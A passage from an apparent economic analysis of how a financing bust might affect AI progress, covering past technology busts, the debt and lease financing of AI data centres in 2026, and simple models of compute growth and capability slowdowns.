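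Meanwhile capacity had grown even faster than traffic. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American carriers increased their long-distance fibre about fivefold, and better optical equipment let each strand carry about a hundred times as much. Potential capacity rose about 500-fold. Total demand for long-distance transmission rose only about fourfold, because voice calls and private business lines, which made up most of it at the start, grew much more slowly than the internet. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, blame the crash on investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded traffic.

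How much of the network stood idle depends on what is counted. Laser Focus World reported an estimate that traffic filled 5% to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that was fully ready for use. It attributed the low figure partly to traffic being divided among many competing carriers and partly to building for growth that never came. It also mentioned a claim that 95% of the long-distance fibre in Oregon lay unused, but carriers deliberately installed spare strands for later use. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, a study of American fibre networks, separated the routes that companies owned from those they had swapped with or leased from one another. It concluded that, contrary to part of the usual account, the physical building had not been excessive.

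Whatever the exact share, the spare capacity explains how traffic could keep growing without much new investment. If traffic fills 10% of a network and doubles every year, it takes 3.3 years to fill the rest. Starting from 5% it takes 4.3 years, and from 15% it takes 2.7. Busy routes would fill sooner, but the industry as a whole could stop laying long-distance fibre for several years without holding back its users. The cables also remained usable after their owners went bankrupt, and buyers acquired the networks for a fraction of what they had cost. Railways, Fenollosa's preferred comparison, illustrate the same point with track.

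However, traffic measures how much a network is used, while its capability is closer to the speed of the fastest new link on sale. Carriers with idle fibre had little reason to buy faster equipment, so its makers lost customers even as traffic grew. A forecaster who looked only at traffic would miss that kind of slowdown.

### Solar panels and the slump of 2022

Solar manufacturing went through a similar glut. Private investors and banks had financed new factories, and governments had supported the industry with cheap credit in China, a U.S. federal loan guarantee for Solyndra, and subsidies for installing panels in Europe. By 2011 the factories could make far more panels than customers wanted at the going price. Solyndra failed that year, Germany's Q-Cells in 2012, and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, in 2013. Spending on new factory equipment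 fell by well over half.

Over the same period, the price of a solar module fell from nearly $2 per watt to well under $1. The world installed roughly 30 gigawatts of panels in 2011 and between 35 and 40 in 2013, so buyers of solar power might have seen little sign of a bust. But cheap panels caused the bankruptcies at least as much as they resulted from them, so the episode does not show that company failures help a technology progress. The winners were makers of ordinary silicon panels. Solyndra had built its business on an unusual tube-shaped design that avoided silicon, and the price collapse removed most of the reason to develop it further. Falling module prices do not reflect the loss of alternatives like this one, which might have improved with more time.

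In 2022, rising interest rates set off a slump across the technology industry. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, lost about a third of its value, and venture capital investment fell by about a third from the previous year's record. In November, Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best ECI score kept rising at roughly its normal pace until GPT-4 appeared the following March.

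AI capability advanced during the 2022 slump, but the funding that mattered to AI continued. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending that year, and Microsoft was still backing OpenAI. By the definitions used here, 2022 was a sell-off with a funding squeeze for start-ups, not a financing bust for frontier AI. The flat stretch after GPT-4 is also unlikely to be a delayed effect of the slump, because AI chip sales surged in 2023.

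### Public and private money

A few officials could end much of the early work on AI. In 1988, DARPA supplied $187 million of the $274 million (68%) that the US government spent on AI research. When one agency provides that much of the funding, a new director or a single unfavourable report can end a line of research across a whole country. Public money can also return for reasons largely unrelated to profit. The American revival of 1983 owed much to fear of Japan, and Britain launched its £350 million Alvey programme for computing in the same year.

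Private money is harder to cut off, because a company that one bank has refused can ask another. But having many investors protects a field much less against a shared mistake than against one person's bad judgment. Lenders and investors read the same forecasts and watch the same share prices. Many telecoms investors had relied on the same false growth rate, so they were wrong together and lost confidence at the same time.

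In the older AI busts, when public or private funding fell, the other partly replaced it. IBM paid for speech research after DARPA had stopped. Later, government contracts helped keep Dragon Systems alive in its early years, when the Bakers had lost one commercial backer and one of their first customers had folded. This may not happen again. In *Implications for AI Research*, an analysis of what the expert-systems bust might mean for the present boom, Senator warns that the busts that follow commercial booms also damage research funding. Public budgets are also far smaller now relative to the cost of the work. A government that wanted to replace the private money behind frontier AI would have to spend well beyond the budget of any ordinary research programme.

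The older research was cheap enough to rescue when funding fell. When McCarthy and Marvin Minsky founded MIT's AI project in 1957, they asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and agreed to supervise some graduate students in return. DARPA's entire speech programme of the 1970s cost about $15 million. Haigh is right that computers were expensive by the standards of the time, but researchers seldom had to buy a much larger one each year to keep pace. Frontier developers have been doing something close to that, and the main uncertainty in any forecast of a bust's effects is how far progress depends on it.

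Other industries also paid for most of the improvement in the computers that AI used. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current boom, ran on graphics chips developed mostly for video games. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, the next generation might arrive late, which was hardly a concern in 1990.

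### Why the telecoms comparison may be too comforting

Of the five cases, the telecoms crash looks most like a possible AI bust because it involved heavy borrowing, a rush to build, and a technology that people wanted. That resemblance doesn't by itself show that AI would also keep improving on the equipment left behind.

After the dot-com bust, the internet could become more useful without more long-distance fibre. Programmers could write a better search engine or web shop for the existing network, and with 90% of its capacity idle, traffic could double three times before filling it. AI developers, by contrast, mostly complain of having too few chips. If a laboratory already keeps its chips busy and its next model needs twice as much compute, it has to buy chips, divert chips from serving customers, find better methods, or wait. Fibre also lasts for decades, while AI chips lose much of their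 value within a few years.

The comparison could also be too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI laboratory could use cheap computing time from a failed rival to research more efficient models, whereas a telecoms company could not use idle fibre to invent better fibre. Whether that would make up for the missing purchases depends on how much compute became available, who got it, and how long the chips kept working.

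### How little five cases can prove

The cases refute the idea that a bust always stops technical progress, since one clear exception is enough, and the telecoms and solar crashes both come close to being one. They are almost useless for estimating how often busts stop progress. If we generously assume that progress continued in all five cases, and that each bust had the same independent chance q of stopping it, the probability of seeing no stoppage would be (1 − q)^5. If q were 45%, that probability would still be 5%, so the record is compatible at the usual 95% level with almost half of all busts stopping progress. Two of the five are also doubtful as busts, because American funders mostly redirected their money in the 1970s and the largest companies spent more in 2022. Excluding those two raises the upper limit for q to 63%.

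Even that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. The two AI episodes involved many of the same agencies and people, so they are not independent. The measures of progress also differ from case to case, and someone choosing them afterwards can easily pick one that kept rising. Historians remember backpropagation because it eventually succeeded, but they probably don't know about any equally good idea that was abandoned in a bust for lack of a few salaries.

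| Bust | Who paid | Fall in money | Technical measure | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts, 1970s | ARPA/DARPA; British research council | Small at the three main US universities; severe in Britain and in US robotics | Speech vocabulary: about 1,000 words in 1976, 5,000 in 1984 | Most researchers; IBM's speech work |
| AI bust, late 1980s | DARPA, large companies, start-up investors | Lisp workstation market collapsed; one DARPA budget line fell 37%, 1991–96 | Speech vocabulary: 5,000 words in 1984, 23,000 in 1997 | Neural networks, statistical methods, university departments |
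| Telecoms, 2000–03 | Shareholders and lenders | US capital spending roughly halved in three years | US internet traffic doubled in 2001 | Fibre networks, under new owners |
| Solar, 2011–13 | Investors and banks, with state support | Spending on factory equipment fell by well over half | Module prices more than halved; yearly installations grew | Factories and silicon technology |
| Technology slump, 2022 | Stock-market and venture investors | Nasdaq and venture capital each fell about a third; cloud companies' capital spending rose | Best ECI score rose about 7 points in the year to March 2023 | Nearly all frontier AI work |

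## Where a loss of financing would cut AI spending first

Which AI spending a bust would cut, and how soon, depends on how it is financed. In the slump of 2022, the largest cloud companies kept building data centres because they could pay for them from their own earnings. By 2026 most of them were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and younger companies were buying chips with loans worth several times their yearly revenue.

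*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), covers this change. The bank's economists expect AI to need investment worth more than 3% of American GDP every year from 2025 to 2032, according to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026). By comparison, American railways took 2.2% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, and telecoms 1.1% between 1996 and 2003, according to estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh cited in The Business Times' *Why the AI boom may pose more peril to US markets*.

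### What the largest companies earn and borrow

The safest money is the cash hyperscalers earn from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that this cash would cover $1.4 trillion of the $2.9 trillion the world would spend on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028, according to The New Indian Express' *Frontier tech in a bubble wrap*. Lenders can't withdraw it, but it would shrink if advertisers and shoppers spent less, perhaps in a recession an AI crash had helped to cause. Shareholders could also persuade managers to put less of it into data centres.

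Free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure, shows whether those earnings cover its investment. Singh reports in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* that free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's was nearly minus $35 billion, down from $430 million a year earlier, while Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion. But a company with negative free cash flow may still fund most of its own construction. If it earns $80 billion and spends $100 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and its earnings cover four fifths of the spending.

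Bonds fill much of the gap. Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion in bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), writing for the business school IESE, also put the 2025 total above $100 billion. For 2026, Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* cites an ECB count of more than $200 billion in the American market alone. The Greek news site Enikos, in *Τα γιγαντιαία χρέη της βιομηχανίας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης προκαλούν εκνευρισμό στους επενδυτές*, reports that the four largest companies had borrowed $214 billion by October, up from $83 billion in all of 2025. These counts cover different companies and kinds of debt, so the difference between two of them is not a reliable measure of borrowing in any single quarter. Together they show that borrowing has at least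 roughly doubled in a year. Morgan Stanley had allowed for only $200 billion of corporate bonds over its whole four-year period.

Investors with doubts about a company rated AA- or higher usually ask for more interest and seldom refuse outright to lend. The ECB says hyperscalers often have such ratings. By November 2026, investors were already charging hyperscalers more interest than they charged other companies with the same ratings, especially on long loans. The ECB thought this might mean that investors found the ratings, which rest partly on assumptions about future revenue growth, too generous.

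Even a sound company can run into investors' limits on how much they may hold of one borrower or industry. *US hyperscalers’ euro thirst* (Dolan, 2026) describes the ECB's concern that funds would have to sell other companies' bonds to make room for more hyperscaler debt. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that borrowing for advanced computing had already reached $680 billion by October 2026. It made up nearly a third of all new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

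### Leases and private lenders

Hyperscalers also obtain data centres without borrowing in their own names, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls "shadow borrowing". In the usual arrangement, as BIS researchers describe it, a group of investors sets up a separate company, often called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows to build the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees. The hyperscaler's rent repays the vehicle's loans, but most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

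Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a large example. According to ServerNews' *С глаз — долой, с баланса — вон*, which draws on the Financial Times, the project's financing vehicle raised about $27 billion in loans from Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and others, and $3 billion from the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta promised to compensate the investors if it does not renew the lease and the data centre is then worth less than an agreed amount. A few weeks later, Meta raised another $30 billion by selling bonds, which was easier because the Hyperion loans did not count as its debt.

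The ECB estimates that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets. The figure in the title of Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* is for eight companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and the chip designer Broadcom. The Federal Reserve's total for seven companies, without Anthropic, is above $3 trillion. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* divides this into over $1 trillion for leases that have not yet begun and over $2 trillion for contracts with guaranteed payments and guarantees of equipment's future value. Some companies account for a large share on their own. Singh puts Meta's future spending commitments at $825 billion and Alphabet's at more than $1 trillion.

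These sums overstate the burden if read as ordinary debt, because they add up many years of payments without discounting the later ones. For example, a promise to pay $10 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $150 billion, but at 6% interest it is equivalent to owing about $97 billion today. Some guarantees may never cost anything, and the totals can include the same data centre twice, as with announced investments.

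In a bust, a hyperscaler that has signed a lease must still pay for the data centre even if it has too few customers, so chips that are already running would probably keep running. But the payments would also use up cash that might have bought new chips. A signed lease also does not guarantee that anyone will finish the building. Smith, Van Estrop and Hopkins, in *Data centre boom offers acid test for Europe’s capital markets*, quote a Barclays banker who says that most of the capital spending falls in the roughly two years of construction. If lenders withdraw before construction ends, the data centre may not be finished, even if the tenant is still willing to pay rent.

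Much of the money for these projects is private credit, which comes from investment funds and insurers rather than banks or the public bond market. Morgan Stanley expected it to supply $800 billion by 2028, four times as much as corporate bonds. Private lenders would probably stop lending if they came to doubt the tenant or the resale value of the equipment, or if their own investors wanted money back. ServerNews reports that one such lender, Blue Owl, has already become more cautious about deals with Oracle, a software company that now builds data centres for OpenAI. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* cites a warning from the rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. Those borrowers would need new money even if they built nothing more.

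The ECB compares the rapid shift towards debt with the dot-com and subprime mortgage bubbles, though it does not call AI a bubble. The shift resembles subprime mostly because it is hard to tell who would bear the losses. A pension fund may hold a vehicle's safer debt and a high-yield bond fund its riskier debt, while the hyperscaler has guaranteed part of the value. The ECB's economists add that lenders could lose money even if AI transforms the economy, because cheap credit can fund too many data centres.

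Slok (2026) argues that this boom has steadier funding than earlier ones. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds can wait decades for their money, whereas bank depositors can withdraw theirs overnight, so a lender with a 20-year horizon suits a data centre with a 20-year useful life. This is a good argument for the buildings but applies poorly to the chips. The Business Times reckons that a chip may cover its costs for only two to five years, and the ECB points out that much of the debt will outlast the chips it paid for. If Slok is right, a sudden forced sale of existing data centres is less likely, but the industry's growth depends on new loans every year, which even patient lenders can refuse.

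### Companies that live on outside money

Neoclouds have few other sources of money. Enikos reports that only two of the ten publicly traded neoclouds are profitable, and that the ten together owe $100 billion, three times their annual revenue. More than half of that debt dates from 2026. When a company owes three times its revenue, interest takes 30% of revenue at a rate of 10%, and 45% at a rate of 15%, before the company pays for electricity or repays any of the loan. If rates rise, the company pays more on its fixed-rate loans only when it has to replace them.

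CoreWeave, the largest listed neocloud, has secured some of its loans with its chips and customer contracts. Au explains in *The AI boom is showing signs of a bubble* that if more efficient chips or stiffer competition pushed rents down, CoreWeave would earn less and the chips securing its loans would lose value. Lenders would then have two reasons to refuse a new loan. A neocloud that couldn't get new loans would have to stop ordering chips almost at once.

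AI developers depend more on selling shares to help pay for their researchers and R&D compute. Investors were unusually willing to buy them in 2026. The ECB estimates that companies listing on American exchanges will raise about $212 billion this year, up from $44 billion in 2025. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Reported losses are a poor guide to how much cash a developer needs. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper in the first half of 2026, but Au notes that this loss came largely from revaluing its financing, which used no cash.

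A fall in share prices first makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. A developer worth $1 trillion can raise $20 billion by giving up about 2% of the company. If its value drops to $250 billion, it can still raise that sum, but must give up about 7%. The greater danger is that investors stop buying new shares at any reasonable price, as they often do in a falling market. Shareholders cannot demand their money back, so an AI developer could survive longer than a neocloud with a loan due, but it would do so by cutting whatever its customers didn't pay for.

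The least dependable money comes from companies that fund their own customers. According to The Business Times, Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases on a campus for it, and OpenAI will fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and has agreed to buy computing time that CoreWeave cannot sell. Anthropic can borrow from Broadcom, or a partner Broadcom chooses, to pay rent on equipment. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, counted more than $100 billion in shares that chipmakers and hyperscalers have bought in AI developers and cloud start-ups. He called these stakes small for the buyers but "critical for the smaller firms".

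Nvidia's financing of its customers makes its sales a less reliable sign of demand, because some of the money it receives for chips was originally its own. A chipmaker can afford to finance customers while chips sell well, so this help would tend to disappear when customers needed it most. But a rich supplier also has a strong motive to rescue a large customer for a year or two. The Federal Reserve allows that the largest companies might absorb the losses and spare everyone else, or might turn out to have much more at stake than their balance sheets show.

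### Could shares crash while investment held up?

Todd has argued that AI shares could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenues depend little on the state of the economy. In the 2022 slump, shares fell without a large drop in investment. But Todd now finds the argument weaker than when he first made it, because lenders finance more of the computing power and capital expenditure takes a larger share of hyperscalers' revenue. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2026 of "rising leverage in the AI ecosystem".

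The four largest hyperscalers are on course to spend about $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and by October they had borrowed $214 billion. If all of that borrowing went into capital expenditure, it covered about 40% of their spending up to October, or about 30% of the whole year's. The true share is probably lower, because companies also borrow to replace old loans and to hold cash in reserve. By this rough estimate, if nobody would lend to these four companies but their earnings held up, they could still spend between $420 billion and $490 billion a year, compared with over $350 billion in 2025.

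For these four companies, Todd is still largely right that a fall in share prices need not cause a collapse in investment. But they plan to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027, and without loans they could fund only about half of that. Lenders and chipmakers who had counted on the full amount could be in serious trouble, even though spending would be no lower than two years earlier. The Business Times similarly says the real test is whether the industry can survive if spending merely stops accelerating, because interest and rent stay fixed.

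His argument applies much less to the rest of the industry. Big technology companies' cash flow covers 48% of AI infrastructure spending worldwide, according to Morgan Stanley, so losing all outside money would cut the total by about half. Neoclouds and independent data-centre builders would lose the most, followed by Oracle, which owes $169 billion, and the developers that rent from these companies. Asianet Newsable reports that borrowers with weaker credit were already paying much more for capital by November 2026, while the strongest hyperscalers could still sell bonds.

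Data-centre construction also depends on more than money. By one count, local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of American projects in the first half of 2026, and others were waiting for power or buildings. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried about having chips he could not plug in. If a builder has more projects than it can power, a moderate loss of funding might mainly remove projects from the queue, and actual construction would fall less than planned construction.

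Some buyers would probably keep spending. Microsoft could use its surplus to buy data centres cheaply from distressed companies, and so could Amazon or Alphabet if they slowed their own building. Governments might also invest for reasons other than profit. Smith and colleagues quote a lawyer who says that much of the growth in Europe comes from countries that want their own digital infrastructure, and Italy has given one data-centre builder priority for permits. But replacing the hyperscalers' money would cost a government far more than speeding up permits. The ECB says debt is already high in many advanced economies and borrowing has become more expensive for their governments.

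Chinese developers raise much of their money at home, so American lenders could not cut them off directly. If American developers ran short of funds, the Chinese ones might gain on them. But trade restrictions limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, and an American crash could scare Chinese investors too.

### How fast the chips would run out

The earlier example of an industry with 100 units of installed compute left out improvements in chips. In this fuller version, which is also invented, the industry bought 60 units last year, retires 15% of its stock each year, and gets 35% more computing power per dollar each year. After one year it has

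stock = 100 × 0.85 + 60 × s × 1.35

where s is this year's spending as a multiple of last year's. A rise of 70% makes s equal to 1.7, which matches the growth in sales that Nvidia forecast for next year, according to Dolan. The last column assumes that spending then stays at its new level.

| Change in spending | New compute | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 70% | 138 | 223 | 375 |
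| None | 81 | 166 | 250 |
| Down 50% | 41 | 126 | 161 |
| Down 80% | 16 | 101 | 108 |

Halving the spending would therefore leave the industry with about 1.26 times as much compute as before, compared with 2.2 times if the boom had continued. Spending would have to fall by about 80% for the stock of compute to stop growing. A financing bust of the size Morgan Stanley's figures suggest, with all outside money gone, would sharply slow that growth but not end it.

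The result depends heavily on how long chips last. If a third of them retired each year, halving the spending would raise the stock by only 7%, and a 59% cut would stop its growth. If half retired each year, a 38% cut would stop it. But The Business Times's figure of two to five years is the period in which a chip can earn back its price, and many chips work for longer. In a bust, the owner has already paid for the chip and will keep it running as long as its rent covers electricity and upkeep. Some chips would still go out of use because rents fell too low, or because power was short and newer chips do more with the same electricity.

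The table also assumes that spending adds computing power within the same year. Todd thinks past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth, so a cut today might take a couple of years to show. Construction times partly support this view, because a company halfway through a building has good reason to finish it. But the company may not yet have paid for the chips, and if it cancels the order in the spring, the building could be empty by the autumn. A long bust might also slow the improvement of chips, because their designers would have less to spend. If chips stopped improving, halving spending would raise the stock from 100 to 115 instead of 126.

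### Paying customers or research

A developer short of money has to choose between using chips to serve customers, who pay at once, and using them for research, which may bring in revenue in a year or two. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer uses 100 units of compute, 60 for customers and 40 for R&D. Each unit costs $1 billion a year to rent and earns $1.5 billion a year when it serves customers. Staff and other costs come to $20 billion. The developer takes in $90 billion and spends $120 billion, and investors supply the other $30 billion.

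If customers need 50% more compute the following year, they will use 90 units. If chips are the only limit and the developer's supply grows by 26%, as the industry's does when spending halves, the developer has 126 units, which leaves 36 for research. If investors also stop paying, the developer can rent only what its income covers. It takes in $135 billion and spends $90 billion on serving customers and $20 billion on staff, which leaves $25 billion, enough for 25 units of research compute.

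| Use of compute | This year | Next year, chips scarce | Next year, cash scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Research | 40 | 36 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 126 | 115 |

In both cases R&D compute falls while total compute rises. When chips are the limit, this happens whenever customers' use grows by more than the developer's supply does. Here that means growth in customers' use of more than about 43%, which is easily possible for a popular product. In a boom, supply would have grown to 223 units, and the same customer use would have left 133 for research.

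Lower chip rents might reduce the cuts. If rents fell by a quarter and prices to customers held, the developer without investors could afford about 63 units for research, more than it used before the bust. But it might be tied to a contract at the old rent, and rival developers with lower costs would probably cut their own prices. If competition forced it to cut its prices by a quarter too, it could afford only about 18 units for research.

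Developers can protect their research by raising prices, moving customers to smaller models, or limiting free use, which takes up chips without bringing in much money. They have a strong reason to do so, because a developer that stops improving its models may lose customers to one that hasn't. Google's researchers are better protected than most, since Alphabet can pay for their experiments out of its advertising revenue for as long as its managers choose to. An independent laboratory that cannot sell shares has to fund its research with revenue from customers.

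## How much slower capability would grow with less compute

How much a shortage of research chips slows progress depends on how much AI models improve with more training compute and how much finding better methods depends on compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines these two factors in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

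### From compute to time horizon

The model starts from effective compute, counted here as training compute, C, times the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, A. METR's time horizon, Y, depends only on this product:

Y = F(A × C)

Doubling training compute therefore has the same effect on the horizon as making the algorithms twice as efficient. The shape of F is unspecified at this stage.

A second equation describes how the algorithms improve, where E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant:

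growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

λ measures how much experiments speed up progress. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so past progress slows further progress, and β measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. If β is 1 and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too, λ/β times the growth rate of E. The growing supply of experiments speeds progress up when it is slower than this, and the easy ideas run out and slow it down when it is faster. Whitfill and colleagues think progress takes only months to settle when compute grows as fast as it has recently.

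They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. Training compute then grows at the same rate as R&D compute, algorithms grow at λ/β times that rate, and

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

where s is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ and β are constants, s must have been constant too, even though compute increased enormously. So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves as well, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

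Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%. Doubling all R&D compute lengthens it by about 85% once the extra compute has had its full effect on algorithms.

The equations leave out research staff. This simplifies the result, but it assumes that AI researchers won't speed up progress without more chips. An appendix adds human staff, whose number keeps growing by 60% a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A developer short of money would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

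### The test and the forecasts

If s is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for any fixed set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

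They then fitted parallel lines, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark but the same slope for all. The shared slope had an R² of 0.906, so it explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different starting levels. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the larger and smaller models did not use their compute equally efficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens at the top fitted slightly better still, so returns to compute may be declining.

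This evidence supports only the first equation. The models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them cannot show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms. For that, the paper relies on the two steady trends since 2019. This half of the model is weaker for forecasting a bust, because compute grew quickly throughout those years and nobody has yet observed how research responds when the growth stops.

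Whitfill and colleagues estimated dates using OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implied, a longer delay because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are declining, both delays would be longer, and a 50% success rate on one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

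Those dates are outdated because they start from a seven-month doubling time, and a more recent estimate is four months. Under the proportional rule, compute would have had to grow about 1.75 times as fast to produce that speed-up. But METR attributed Anthropic's recent acceleration mostly to AI's part in the research, not to compute, so the ratio between compute growth and progress can evidently change. The rule is still a reasonable first estimate of how a compute cut would affect today's pace, as long as research still depends on chips about as much as it did.

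### Illustration: compute growth falls from 2.2 to 1.26 times a year

In the earlier example of an industry that halves its spending, installed compute grew 1.26 times in a year, compared with 2.2 times in a continued boom. Suppose that R&D keeps a constant share of it, and that the time horizon was doubling every four months before the bust. Growth rates compare on a logarithmic scale, so

new doubling time = 4 × ln 2.2 / ln 1.26 ≈ 14 months

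Progress would run at 29% of its old rate, a severe slowdown but slightly too fast to count as a capability winter, which requires a rate below one quarter. Users would still see clear improvement, since a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 54 hours over two years, though the old trend would have taken it past 1,000.

Whether the slowdown counts as a winter depends on how fast compute was growing before. Growth of 2.2 times a year matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, but that estimate is based on spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. Chips also improved in that time, so OpenAI's computing power probably grew faster than its spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. Compared with that pace, growth of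 1.26 times a year is a winter, with progress at only 19% of the old rate and a doubling time of about 21 months.

R&D might not keep its share either. In the earlier example of a developer gaining customers, R&D compute fell while the developer's total compute rose. Under the proportional rule, a fall in R&D compute would shrink the time horizon, which is absurd because the developer still has its models and everything it has learned. The rule describes the balance that research reaches after compute has grown steadily for a while, so it fails when that growth stops.

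### Illustration: R&D compute stops growing

When R&D compute is frozen, algorithms are the only source of further progress. The second equation still applies, but E is now a constant. Solving it gives

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t)

where g0 is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at the moment of the freeze and t is the number of years since. The rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Suppose that algorithms were becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and that compute was growing by a factor of 2.2. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.25 and 0.79, which add up to 2.04. If β is 1, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.25 in the first year after the freeze. The logarithm of that factor is 0.81, or 40% of the old total. The table gives each year's progress as a share of the old rate, for three values of β.

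| β | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 35% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 9% |

In the middle row, a four-month doubling time lengthens to about 10 months in the first year of the freeze, 18 in the second and 27 in the third. Progress over the first two years is 31% of its old rate, which is too fast to count as a winter. Over the second and third years it is 18%, which is slow enough to count. Freezing compute can therefore cause a capability winter that begins well after investment has fallen.

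The estimate of 3.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. But when β is 1, the first-year share stays between 35% and 40% across that range, because a field that starts faster also uses up its easy ideas sooner. The result depends more on how fast compute grew earlier. If it grew 3.3 times a year instead of 2.2, the middle row becomes 33%, 18% and 12%.

The value of β matters most, and evidence on it is thin. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the limits of compute growth, guesses with low confidence that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if developers stopped adding both chips and staff. The commenter expects developers to make better use of what they have once they stop expanding at full speed. Under the formula, the rate halves after 1/(β × g0) years, which is ten months if β is 1 and two years if it is 0.4,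 so the guess is at least as optimistic as the top row.

A developer could also hide the slowdown for a while by shifting compute from experiments to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If a developer whose compute had stopped growing raised the training share from 10% to 40%, it could train with four times as much compute, which is nearly two years' growth at the old pace. But its experiments would lose a third of their compute, and its algorithms would improve more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI likewise expects laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two after their total compute begins to grow more slowly.

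A deep cut in R&D compute would be much worse than a freeze. Suppose a developer loses nine tenths of its R&D compute. If it trained its next model from scratch, its algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient before the new model matched the old one. With β at 1, that would take seven years even if the cut didn't slow research. The developer would do better to keep training its existing model, adding a tenth as much compute each year as before. If we treat training as one continuous run and assume research slows by a factor of 2.5, progress falls to about 11% of its old rate in the first year and stays close to 12% in the next two. A failing laboratory might lose this much compute, but the whole industry would lose it only in a bust far more severe than those in the earlier examples.

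### Do better methods need more chips?

The calculation for frozen compute assumes that researchers can keep improving algorithms with the chips they have. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some support for this. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to initial training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. A team could have developed about half of them with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more total computation than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of them used almost no computation because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though developers might need many chips to test them.

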